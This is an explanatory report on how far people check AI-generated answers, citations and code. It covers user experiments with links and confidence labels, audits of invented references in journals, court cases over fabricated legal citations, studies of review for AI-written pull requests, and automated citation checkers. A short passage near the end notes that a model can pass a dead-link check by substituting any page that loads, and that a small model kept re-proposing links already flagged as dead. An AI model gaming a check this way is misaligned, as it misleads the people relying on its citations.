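Hovering over a link is a weak form of checking. The address may show that the page is about the wrong subject, but it can't show whether the page supports the answer. Some participants may also have hovered over a numbered link by accident, which is more likely when five are next to each other. Of the people who saw five links, 58% hovered over at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

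The study has only one trust rating per answer, so it can't show whether checking caused the lower trust. People may have checked the source because they already doubted the answer, which is the theory Ding and colleagues set out to test. They treat trust as the opposite of monitoring. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand next to the car and watch. A bad link could also have created the doubt, or suspicious people might both check more and give lower ratings in general.

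Ding and colleagues compared participants' trust ratings for the three answers before a check with those for the three answers after it. They expected trust to drop after participants found a random link, but it did not change significantly. So there is no sign that checking damaged trust in the chatbot as a whole, though checking could still have changed how people felt about the answer they checked.

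Even the size of the correlation is unclear. The paper describes the measure of checking as 0 or 1 for each answer, but it estimates that relevant links raised this measure by 0.42, which is impossible if participants checked under 10% of the answers. The analysis probably used the number of hovers, in which case a few people who hovered many times could account for much of the result. To find out what checking does to trust, researchers would have to choose at random who opens a link.

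### Source icons and confidence labels

Some chatbots also display small source icons or a statement of how confident the model is. Warren and colleagues tested both on 5,151 US adults in June 2025. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

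Participants rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants also saw a confidence indicator, which the researchers had assigned at random. Showing high confidence instead of low raised their ratings from 3.62 to 3.77, about the same as the difference between right and wrong answers.

The kind of indicator made even less difference. Trust was highest with plain confidence labels and second highest with source icons. Both led to significantly more trust than confidence percentages, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but not significantly more than any other indicator or no indicator.

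When the researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and people trusted right answers almost two standard deviations more than wrong ones. This is expected, because someone who knows the correct answer no longer needs an indicator. In everyday use nobody reveals the correct answer, so the small effects measured before the researchers did so are the ones that matter to users. The experiment also used static screenshots, so participants couldn't open the sources. The results therefore apply only to people who see source icons without clicking on them, and whether the icons would help people who do click remains untested here.

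### Do links help people decide correctly?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured decisions as well as opinions. They asked 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question appeared with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three links, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

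The last column of the table is the average of participants' accuracy on right and wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

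People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links without an explanation instead reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right answers by 6. The rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was.

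Even with links, participants accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, partly because they opened a link for only 28% of the answers that had links and no explanation. If the whole 10-point drop came from the answers for which they opened a link, agreement with those answers must have fallen by about 36 points, from 78% to 42%. The effect of opening a link would be even larger if seeing links made participants who didn't open them more trusting, as Li and Aral's results suggest. This estimate is rough, because people who click may differ from those who don't, and the address alone may have made some people reconsider. However, Warren and colleagues report that in Kim and colleagues' data, participants who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on Theta.

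The links in this experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even those attached to wrong answers. A participant who opened the page on Brazil's population could see that Theta was wrong. This may explain why links helped here, whereas visits to ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy in Yazan and colleagues' study, where sources conflicted.

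Links also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a 7-point scale. Some were confident with good reason, because they had opened a page and rejected Theta's answer, but most had accepted the wrong answer. Participants were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when they saw links, which can be another way to find a mistake.

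The value of explanations and links depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong instead of half, and people react to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. Overall accuracy would then be about 65% with the answer only, 71% with links, 75% with an explanation and 77% with both. Explanations would do better than links because accepting the answer would nearly always be correct. People who accept the remaining wrong answers would be no better off, and may lose the most.

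An explanation can also reveal a mistake. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave the populations of Brazil and South America as 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or missing. However, the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

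### Which designs make checking easier?

Warren and colleagues' interviewees tended to like excerpts next to the answer, and to prefer a panel that unfolds within the conversation to a pop-up window. But the features people say they like in an interview may not change their behavior.

In Warren's (2026) *Show me the evidence*, non-experts judged whether claims were true with the help of an AI system's verdict, and could easily inspect the evidence behind it. They used the evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when the system also gave an explanation in ordinary language. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Kim and colleagues' participants also opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. It seems plausible that people treat a fluent explanation as a substitute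 for the source.

The evidence was available throughout Warren's experiment, so we can't use the results to estimate how much more people check when the evidence is in front of them than when they have only a link. None of the experiments in this section compares a quoted passage with a bare link. The case for excerpts therefore depends on the interviews and on the reasonable assumption that people check more when checking takes less effort.

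Highlighting is another way to direct attention. Li and Aral marked statements in orange if the web contained conflicting evidence, and in some versions also marked well-supported ones in green. Trust fell by 0.16 points, and participants spent about five seconds less on each page. The colours seem to have made people more sceptical without making them read more carefully. Warren and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. They also describe an experiment by Do and colleagues in which highlighting made answers easier to validate and raised trust.

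Confidence labels could affect people in opposite ways. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees would use them to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

| Design | Checking | Accuracy of decisions | Trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three links (Kim and colleagues) | People opened a link for 22–28% of answers | Higher, with good source pages | Higher confidence, even on wrong answers |
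| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | No clear effect | Higher on right answers, lower on wrong ones | Higher confidence |
| Links (Li and Aral) | About six seconds longer per page | No data | Slightly higher trust |
| Five links instead of one (Ding and colleagues) | More people hovered over a link | No data | No clear difference |
| Highlighting of uncertain statements (Li and Aral) | About five seconds less per page | No data | Lower trust |
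| Source icons or confidence labels (Warren and colleagues) | Impossible in a screenshot | No data | Little or no difference from showing nothing |

### Checking a sample of the links

A reader who can't open every link in a long report can open a few at random. Suppose the reader opens five of a report's 40 citations, and 10 of the 40 are bad, meaning that the cited page doesn't support the statement. The best model in Onweller and colleagues' test of research agents had about this failure rate.

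The chance that the first link is good is 30/40. If it is, 29 good links remain among the other 39, so the chance that the second is good too is 29/39, and so on. The chance that all five are good is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) × (26/36) ≈ 0.22

A reader who opens five links therefore has about a 78% chance of finding at least one bad link. Opening ten raises the chance to 96%.

| Bad links among 40 | Chance of finding one by opening 5 | Chance of finding one by opening 10 |
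|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% |
| 10 | 78% | 96% |
| 20 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A spot check will therefore usually expose a report with many bad citations, but it is likely to miss a single one. Even in a report with many, it misses most of them. In the example, the reader finds 1.25 bad links on average, and the other 8.75 are among the 35 unopened ones. The reader knows that the report is unreliable, but not which of the remaining statements to doubt.

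Five good links are less reassuring than they may seem. If 17 of the 40 citations were bad, a random sample of five would still have a 5% chance of containing only good ones. To find a bad link, the reader must also recognise it on opening it. If 10 of the 40 were bad, a reader who missed one bad link in five would have a 69% chance of finding at least one, down from 78% for a reader who recognised them all.

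These figures hold only if the sample is random. Someone who opens the first five links will get a misleading result if the citations get worse towards the end of the report. But a reader who needs only three statements from the report is better off opening the links behind those three, since a random sample of five will probably miss most or all of them.

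## Do professionals check references, code and logs?

Scientists, lawyers and programmers are responsible for what they publish, file or release, so they have more reason to check a model's output than most people who read an AI summary. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from failures that became public, especially references to works that don't exist. These are among the easiest errors to catch, because searching for the title is usually enough.

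### Reviewers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,290 papers for its 2025 meeting after three to five experts had reviewed each one. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, checked the references in 4,841 of these papers and published a list of 100 references that it considered invented. These references came from 53 papers, most of which had only one or two.

According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), GPTZero compiled its list in two steps. Software searched the web and scholarly databases for each reference and tested its web address and DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. Staff then examined the references that the software couldn't verify, to rule out archival sources and works not yet indexed. GPTZero benefits commercially from finding many fakes, but its report gives the full text of each reference, so anyone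 can repeat the search.

Ansari sorted the 100 references by what was wrong with them. In 66, everything was invented, including the authors and the title. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors credited with a paper they never wrote. Four had an identifier that led to a real but different paper, which could satisfy a reviewer who clicks the link but doesn't compare the titles.

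According to Ansari, the reviewers missed the references because each one combined several kinds of deception. However, Ansari gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, so all of them were bound to count as combinations. Some would not have deceived anyone who looked, such as one that names its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and another that names them as John Smith and Jane Doe. It seems more likely that the reviewers hardly read the reference lists, which fits Ansari's other conclusion that peer review currently includes no effective check of citations.

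At least one of the invented references also appears in an early version of a different paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference in training and reproduced it, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from that paper's reference list without using a model.

### Two counts of the same archive

A research letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues covers about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, a release from the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's university. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and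 one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes a procedure for finding fabricated references. For each reference with a DOI or PubMed number, software looked up the identifier and compared the record with the reference. If they didn't match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated only if none of the four had the title. The team also used automatic filters, a language model and manual validation to remove false alarms.

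Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, statistically analyzed 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Preprints are papers that authors post before a journal has reviewed them. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to set aside references to non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, and then tried Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search, for instance because no database lists them. The share without a match was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as ordinary error and anything above it as hallucination.

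For example, suppose that 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.3% had none in 2025. The researchers would then estimate that models invented 0.3% of the references in 2025, without knowing which ones. The actual excess in August 2025 ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. To estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, the researchers assumed that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined a tenth of the papers and scaled up the result.

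Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in over three years. Topaz's team left out references without an identifier, and models may often not supply one when they invent a paper. But Zhao and colleagues' estimate could include real works that the databases had not yet indexed. New papers cite such works more often, although the Google Scholar search should have found many of them. The true number of invented titles probably lies in between.

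### Checking by hand

Both audits detect only titles that don't exist, so they miss references that combine a real title with invented authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found that such combinations are common. The study covered computing education research, including the proceedings of the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium.

Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021. They used software to compare these with the digital library of the ACM, the society that publishes the proceedings, and pick out two kinds of suspicious reference. In the first, the title matched a real ACM paper but the listed authors seemed wrong. In the second, the reference named a computing education venue but a title search found nothing. After some manual sorting, 464 candidates remained. The researchers called a reference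 hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and it contained provably false details, such as a nonexistent page range.

Thirty references in 14 papers met this standard. In 17 of them, the title was real but at least some of the authors were invented, so a search for the title alone would have missed the problem.

Most references that looked suspicious were harmless. Of 828 with apparent errors in the authors' names, 229 were correct in the published PDF and wrong only in the ACM's database, which had, for example, "Ches nevar" for Chesñevar. Another 188 were acceptable variants of a real reference. A reviewer doing these checks would spend much of the time on false alarms, and Denny and colleagues say the work is more than reviewers can be expected to do.

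At the Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The number of affected papers rose only from 3 to 7, because a few papers contained several fakes each. That increase could easily be due to chance, so this study alone is weak evidence of a sharp rise, but it agrees with the larger audits. The totals are certainly too low, because software found no ACM match for 73,968 references and the researchers followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing education venue.

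| Study | What counts as fabricated | Result | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero's list, described by Ansari | Software can't verify the reference, and staff judge it invented | 100 references in 53 of 4,841 papers | Fakes that the software accepts |
| Topaz's letter in *The Lancet* | The identifier doesn't match, and four databases lack the title | 4,046 references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers | References without an identifier, and real titles with invented authors |
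| Zhao and colleagues | The share of titles without a match exceeds its earlier level | An estimated 146,932 references in 2025 | Real titles with invented authors |
| Denny and colleagues | Manual searches find no valid record, and some details are provably false | 30 references in 14 papers | Invented works from outside computing education |

None of these studies counts citations of real papers that don't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues believe such citations are more common than invented titles and harder to detect. A reviewer would have to read the cited paper to detect one.

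### Who lets the invented references through?

An invented reference in a published paper has got past the authors, the reviewers and the journal. Zhao and colleagues partly separated these stages by comparing 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. Some of the unmatched references may have been real works missing from the databases, which nobody had a reason to delete, so the share of fakes that survived could be somewhat lower. But authors also cut references for other reasons, such as lack of space, so not every deletion shows that someone checked.

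The volunteers and software that screen arXiv submissions don't systematically check reference lists. They reject manuscripts with hallucinated references more often than other manuscripts, probably because these manuscripts have other faults too. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in submissions end up on the site.

Hallucinated references are less common in papers with many authors, possibly because more people read the reference list before submission. But authors who cite invented works also tend to have published less, so experience may matter more than the number of readers.

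Fakes are rarely corrected after publication. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland. Many publishers may not have known about the fakes, which would suggest that nobody had checked for them.

Some checks do work. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL, a conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers when it checked the final versions in 2026. Successful checks rarely leave a trace in the published literature.

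### Why a count of fakes is not a checking rate

The share of invented references in papers doesn't show how often authors check, because we don't know how many their drafts contained. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. Suppose that models suggest 5% of the references in new arXiv papers and invent a fifth of these, so that 1% of the references in drafts are invented. The researchers found 0.39% in arXiv papers in August 2025, so authors would have removed about three fifths of the invented references. But if models suggest only 2% of references, drafts would contain 0.4%, and authors would have removed almost none. Similarly, the rise since 2023 doesn't show that scientists have become more careless, since they may just use models more.

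It's also unclear how many of the references came from models. Topaz's team considers language models a likely cause but doesn't rule out paper mills, which produce fake research for sale. People who deliberately publish fake papers have no interest in checking their references. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that two authors appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal, and that those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

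None of these studies recorded whether the models had a search tool when they produced the fake references, but the timing is a clue. Both large audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz's team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That is too short to explain the whole gap, and it can't explain why preprints, which don't have to wait for a journal, show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that assemble citations automatically. If so, search tools have not solved the problem and may have made it worse by encouraging people to leave all the citation work to them. This is a guess, although Rao and colleagues' tests of dead links suggest that research agents with web search still invent some web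 addresses.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts provide better evidence about individual failures, because a judge can ask a lawyer what happened. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

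People who represented themselves account for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers account for 587. The database has only 18 of these lawyers' cases from 2023 and 2024 together, but 207 from 2025 and already 361 from 2026. As with scientific papers, nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Increased attention from judges and opposing lawyers could also explain part of the growth.

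In *United States v. Farris*, a case before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a lawyer with a 40-year career used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal research service Westlaw, and filed briefs that contained AI-generated errors. He conceded that three quotations in the briefs don't appear in any legal authority, and that the briefs misrepresented the holdings of two earlier decisions. He also admitted that he had not adequately reviewed and verified the draft. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

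He had skipped two different checks. He could have detected the invented quotations by searching a legal database for the exact words. The two misrepresented decisions were real, so looking them up by name would have revealed nothing wrong. He would have had to read them and compare them with the brief, just as a reader has to read a linked page to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

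In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had used AI to draft most or all of a brief and then "failed to verify the accuracy" of what it produced. The court also found that she had not been forthcoming when it asked about this. Vaquill quotes the court as saying that it would probably have imposed a smaller penalty if she had accepted responsibility.

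The lawyer in *Farris* had a product from a company with a large legal database, but we usually don't know which tool a lawyer used. The database that records these cases lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries that involve American lawyers. Where it names one, ChatGPT is the most common, and roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. Even when the product is named, we can't tell from that whether the model searched for the cases it cited or wrote them from memory.

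### Who reads the code that agents write?

Software companies keep better records of checking than courts or journals do. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before someone merges it into the project. The system stores each step, so researchers can count successful reviews as well as missing ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

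| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The company now had about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only one and a half times as many reviewers. If the shares in the table start from a similar period, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. So the developers did more detailed reviewing in total, but far too little to keep up with the new volume. The number of pull requests that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold.

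He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers paid less attention to AI-written code. When they compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The decline in reviewing therefore seems to come from the volume of code and the company's shift to automatic review.

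The missing reviews did no obvious harm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of merged changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-authored change. But He and colleagues stress that these measures miss many defects, including code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it isn't typical.

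The review figures cover only checks by a second person. The developer who gave the agent the task may or may not have read every line and run the program before submitting it. An approval without a comment is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who reads the code carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment.

### The same question across many projects

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers one company, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to be formally reviewed by another person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

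However, the gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor equal weight. Suppose nine developers get most of their AI-written changes reviewed, and a tenth merges hundreds without review. The tenth developer pulls down the rate per pull request but hardly affects the average per person. Review rates were especially low for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Most developers may therefore review AI code much as they review other code, while a small group may produce a large amount that nobody else reads.

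*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Pull requests written this way were approved faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the project's code than when they came from core members. The reverse was true for code written without AI. This is worrying because contributors with little ownership know the project less well, but they may also take on simpler tasks that need less review.

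Other research finds that reviewers pay closer attention once a review has started. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review and that AI agents carry out a substantial part of the reviews that take place. Both findings can be true, since a project can skip many reviews and do the rest thoroughly. However, He and colleagues found no increase in review rounds at their company.

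### Re-running analyses and opening logs

These studies record comments and approvals, but none reports how often developers re-ran an agent's code or tested it by hand. Many projects run automatic tests on every pull request, so code that nobody read may still have passed some checks. However, such tests can miss a wrong input, as in the library example.

The pull request studies are also a poor guide to how data analysts check AI-assisted work. An analyst may run a program once, copy the number into a presentation and never open the code again. If the number is wrong, the program doesn't crash and nobody submits a bug fix, so He and colleagues' measures of harm would not detect the error. To find out whether analysts check, researchers would have to observe them at work and record whether they open the source table, read the code or repeat the calculation.

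Even less is known about provenance records. None of the studies of references, court filings or code measured how often anyone opened a log of a model's tool calls. He and colleagues had the company's usage data for two AI coding tools, but used it only to measure how many lines the AI wrote or suggested, how many suggestions developers accepted, and how much they spent. A company could fairly easily record how often developers open an agent's log, and whether they do so routinely or only after something has gone wrong.

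Such a log would have been useful in *Fletcher*. The lawyer named two legal research services among her sources, but according to Vaquill, the court did not establish which of them had produced the errors. A complete record of the tool calls would have shown what each service returned, and whether the invented quotations were in those results or first appeared when the model wrote the brief.

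## Can a program do the checking?

Ordinary readers open few links, and NeurIPS reviewers let through references that a title search would have exposed. A program can check every citation in every answer, and it costs far less than human checkers. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Liu and colleagues' paid raters made about 15 judgements an hour for $15. At that rate, checking a report with 100 citations would take nearly seven hours and cost $100.

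Deterministic checks apply a fixed rule that gives the same verdict every time. Other checks require a judgement about meaning, which developers usually leave to a judge model.

| Question | What the program does | Does it need a model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference exist? | Looks up the identifier and title in databases | Not for exact matches, often for near matches |
| Does the page load? | Requests the address | No |
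| Does the page contain the quoted words? | Searches the text | No |
| Does the page support the claim? | Compares the meaning of the two | Yes |
| Does the code give the same result? | Runs it again on the same inputs | No, but someone has to decide whether it was the right calculation |

### Does the reference exist?

Most of the checking consists of comparing text. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tests each field of the bibliographic entries that such agents write. Fixed comparisons settled 94.1% of the fields. A model judged the rest, and in a sample of 521 it agreed with a human annotator on 80.4%. The model tended to be too strict. For example, when an entry gave the DOI of a preprint and the database had the DOI of the published version, the model marked an error, but the annotator recognised two versions of the same work.

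Complete tools have more trouble, because they first have to extract the references from a document. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had found by hand that 71 were genuine and 33 had a problem, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a DOI that doesn't resolve.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were wrong |
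|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 53% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 49% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 69% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 53% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the genuine references. HalRef flagged 75% of the genuine references and 73% of the bad ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in these documents. HalRef is designed for papers in one conference's format, which may have hurt its results.

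A tool can flag a genuine reference because it misreads the PDF, or because its databases lack the work or have an incomplete entry for it. Badalova and Mayr therefore want a person to compare the DOI, title, authors and venue before acting on a flag. Their test is small, and one document accounted for 26 of the 33 problems, so the rates could be quite different on other papers.

Generated test cases can make a checker look better than it is. Rao and colleagues cite CiteAudit, a checker made of several cooperating models, which was right on 97% of generated test cases but only 90% of real ones.

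### Does the page load?

Ordinary software can check whether a page loads. Rao and colleagues found dead links with a program that requested each address as a browser would. It counted an error message or a failed connection as a dead link, except error 403, which usually means the site is blocking automated visitors. The last column of the table gives the dead links with no copy in the Wayback Machine.

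| System | Addresses tested | Dead | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
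| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

These are all older models. The paper reports that the two research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems, and suggests that errors may build up over many rounds of searching and writing. But Gemini's agent accounts for the whole difference. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight simpler systems.

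The last column is less certain than the one before it. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a real page that it never stored counts as invented. The paper calls its rates lower bounds because it excluded blocked and ambiguous pages. That is reasonable for dead links as a whole, but gaps in the archive inflate the share counted as invented.

The rates by field come from 168,021 addresses that three models produced for experts' questions. Overall, 4.2% were dead for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates varied between fields much more for some models than for others. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where GPT-5.1 had 7.1% and Gemini 5.3%. Rao and colleagues point out that medical pages often move or disappear as guidelines change, though this alone can't explain why Claude did so much worse than Gemini.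 For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the software took the addresses from the part of the response that lists search results, so some of these rates may describe pages that the search tool returned rather than links a reader would have seen.

The researchers then turned the procedure into urlhealth, an 83-line Python tool that a model can call to test its own links and replace the bad ones. On 435 of the experts' questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is unclear why GPT-5.1 started at 16.0% when its rate on the full set was 8.5% and urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as dead.

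The final rates also leave out the 10–20% of addresses that urlhealth couldn't classify, mostly because of blocking, paywalls or timeouts. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such addresses from the uncorrected answers in a full browser, and 11% were dead. If the same share was dead after correction, between 1% and 3% of the final links were dead, which is still a large improvement for so little code.

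However, the model has to act on the result. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

The experiment didn't measure whether the new links supported the claims. A model can pass the check for dead links by replacing them with any pages that load, and Onweller and colleagues' results show that a working link may not support the sentence that cites it.

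### Does the page support the claim?

Li and colleagues built a benchmark from seven collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a piece of evidence, with equal numbers of each label. They scored models by macro-F1, which on balanced data is close to the share of correct answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 73% and 79% on the two halves of the benchmark without special training. GPT-3.5 reached about 80% after training on 13,000 examples. On experts' questions, the hardest of the seven collections, no model scored above 62%.

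They also examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66% of them, the model had overlooked or misjudged a detail. In one case, the evidence described a Party leader who had fallen out of favour with the regime, and the model accepted the claim that he had become a traitor. Another 27% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had seen only an extract. Telling the model to be stricter mostly replaced wrongly accepted claims with wrongly rejected ones.

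A much larger comparison followed at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), trained assessors and GPT-4o labelled the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages, marking each sentence as fully, partly or not supported. They agreed on 56% of pairs, compared with about 34% expected by chance given how often each used the three labels. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

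The assessors were often wrong too. Another person judged 537 of the disputed pairs afresh and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others accepted claims that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they knew the claims were true.

Some comparisons from 2026 show closer agreement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found at least 80% agreement for each of its judges, and the newest comparison, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), found about 90% for clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. But *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) still found only moderate agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and experts on reports about computer science.

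| Study | Judge | Agreement with people | Who was more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 56% | The judge |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% for citation recall, 75% for precision | Usually the judge |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Several | 80–90% with the annotator who agreed less | The annotator, compared with GPT-5.2 |
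| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% and 89% with two annotators | The annotators |

In the clinical study, the judge agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other (91%). Whenever it disagreed with one of them, it rated the claim as less supported than the person did, so it accepted nothing that the annotators had rejected. But the sample had only 70 claims, 30 of which the judge rated fully supported. Even with no errors among those 30, the true rate of wrongly accepted claims could be as high as 10%.

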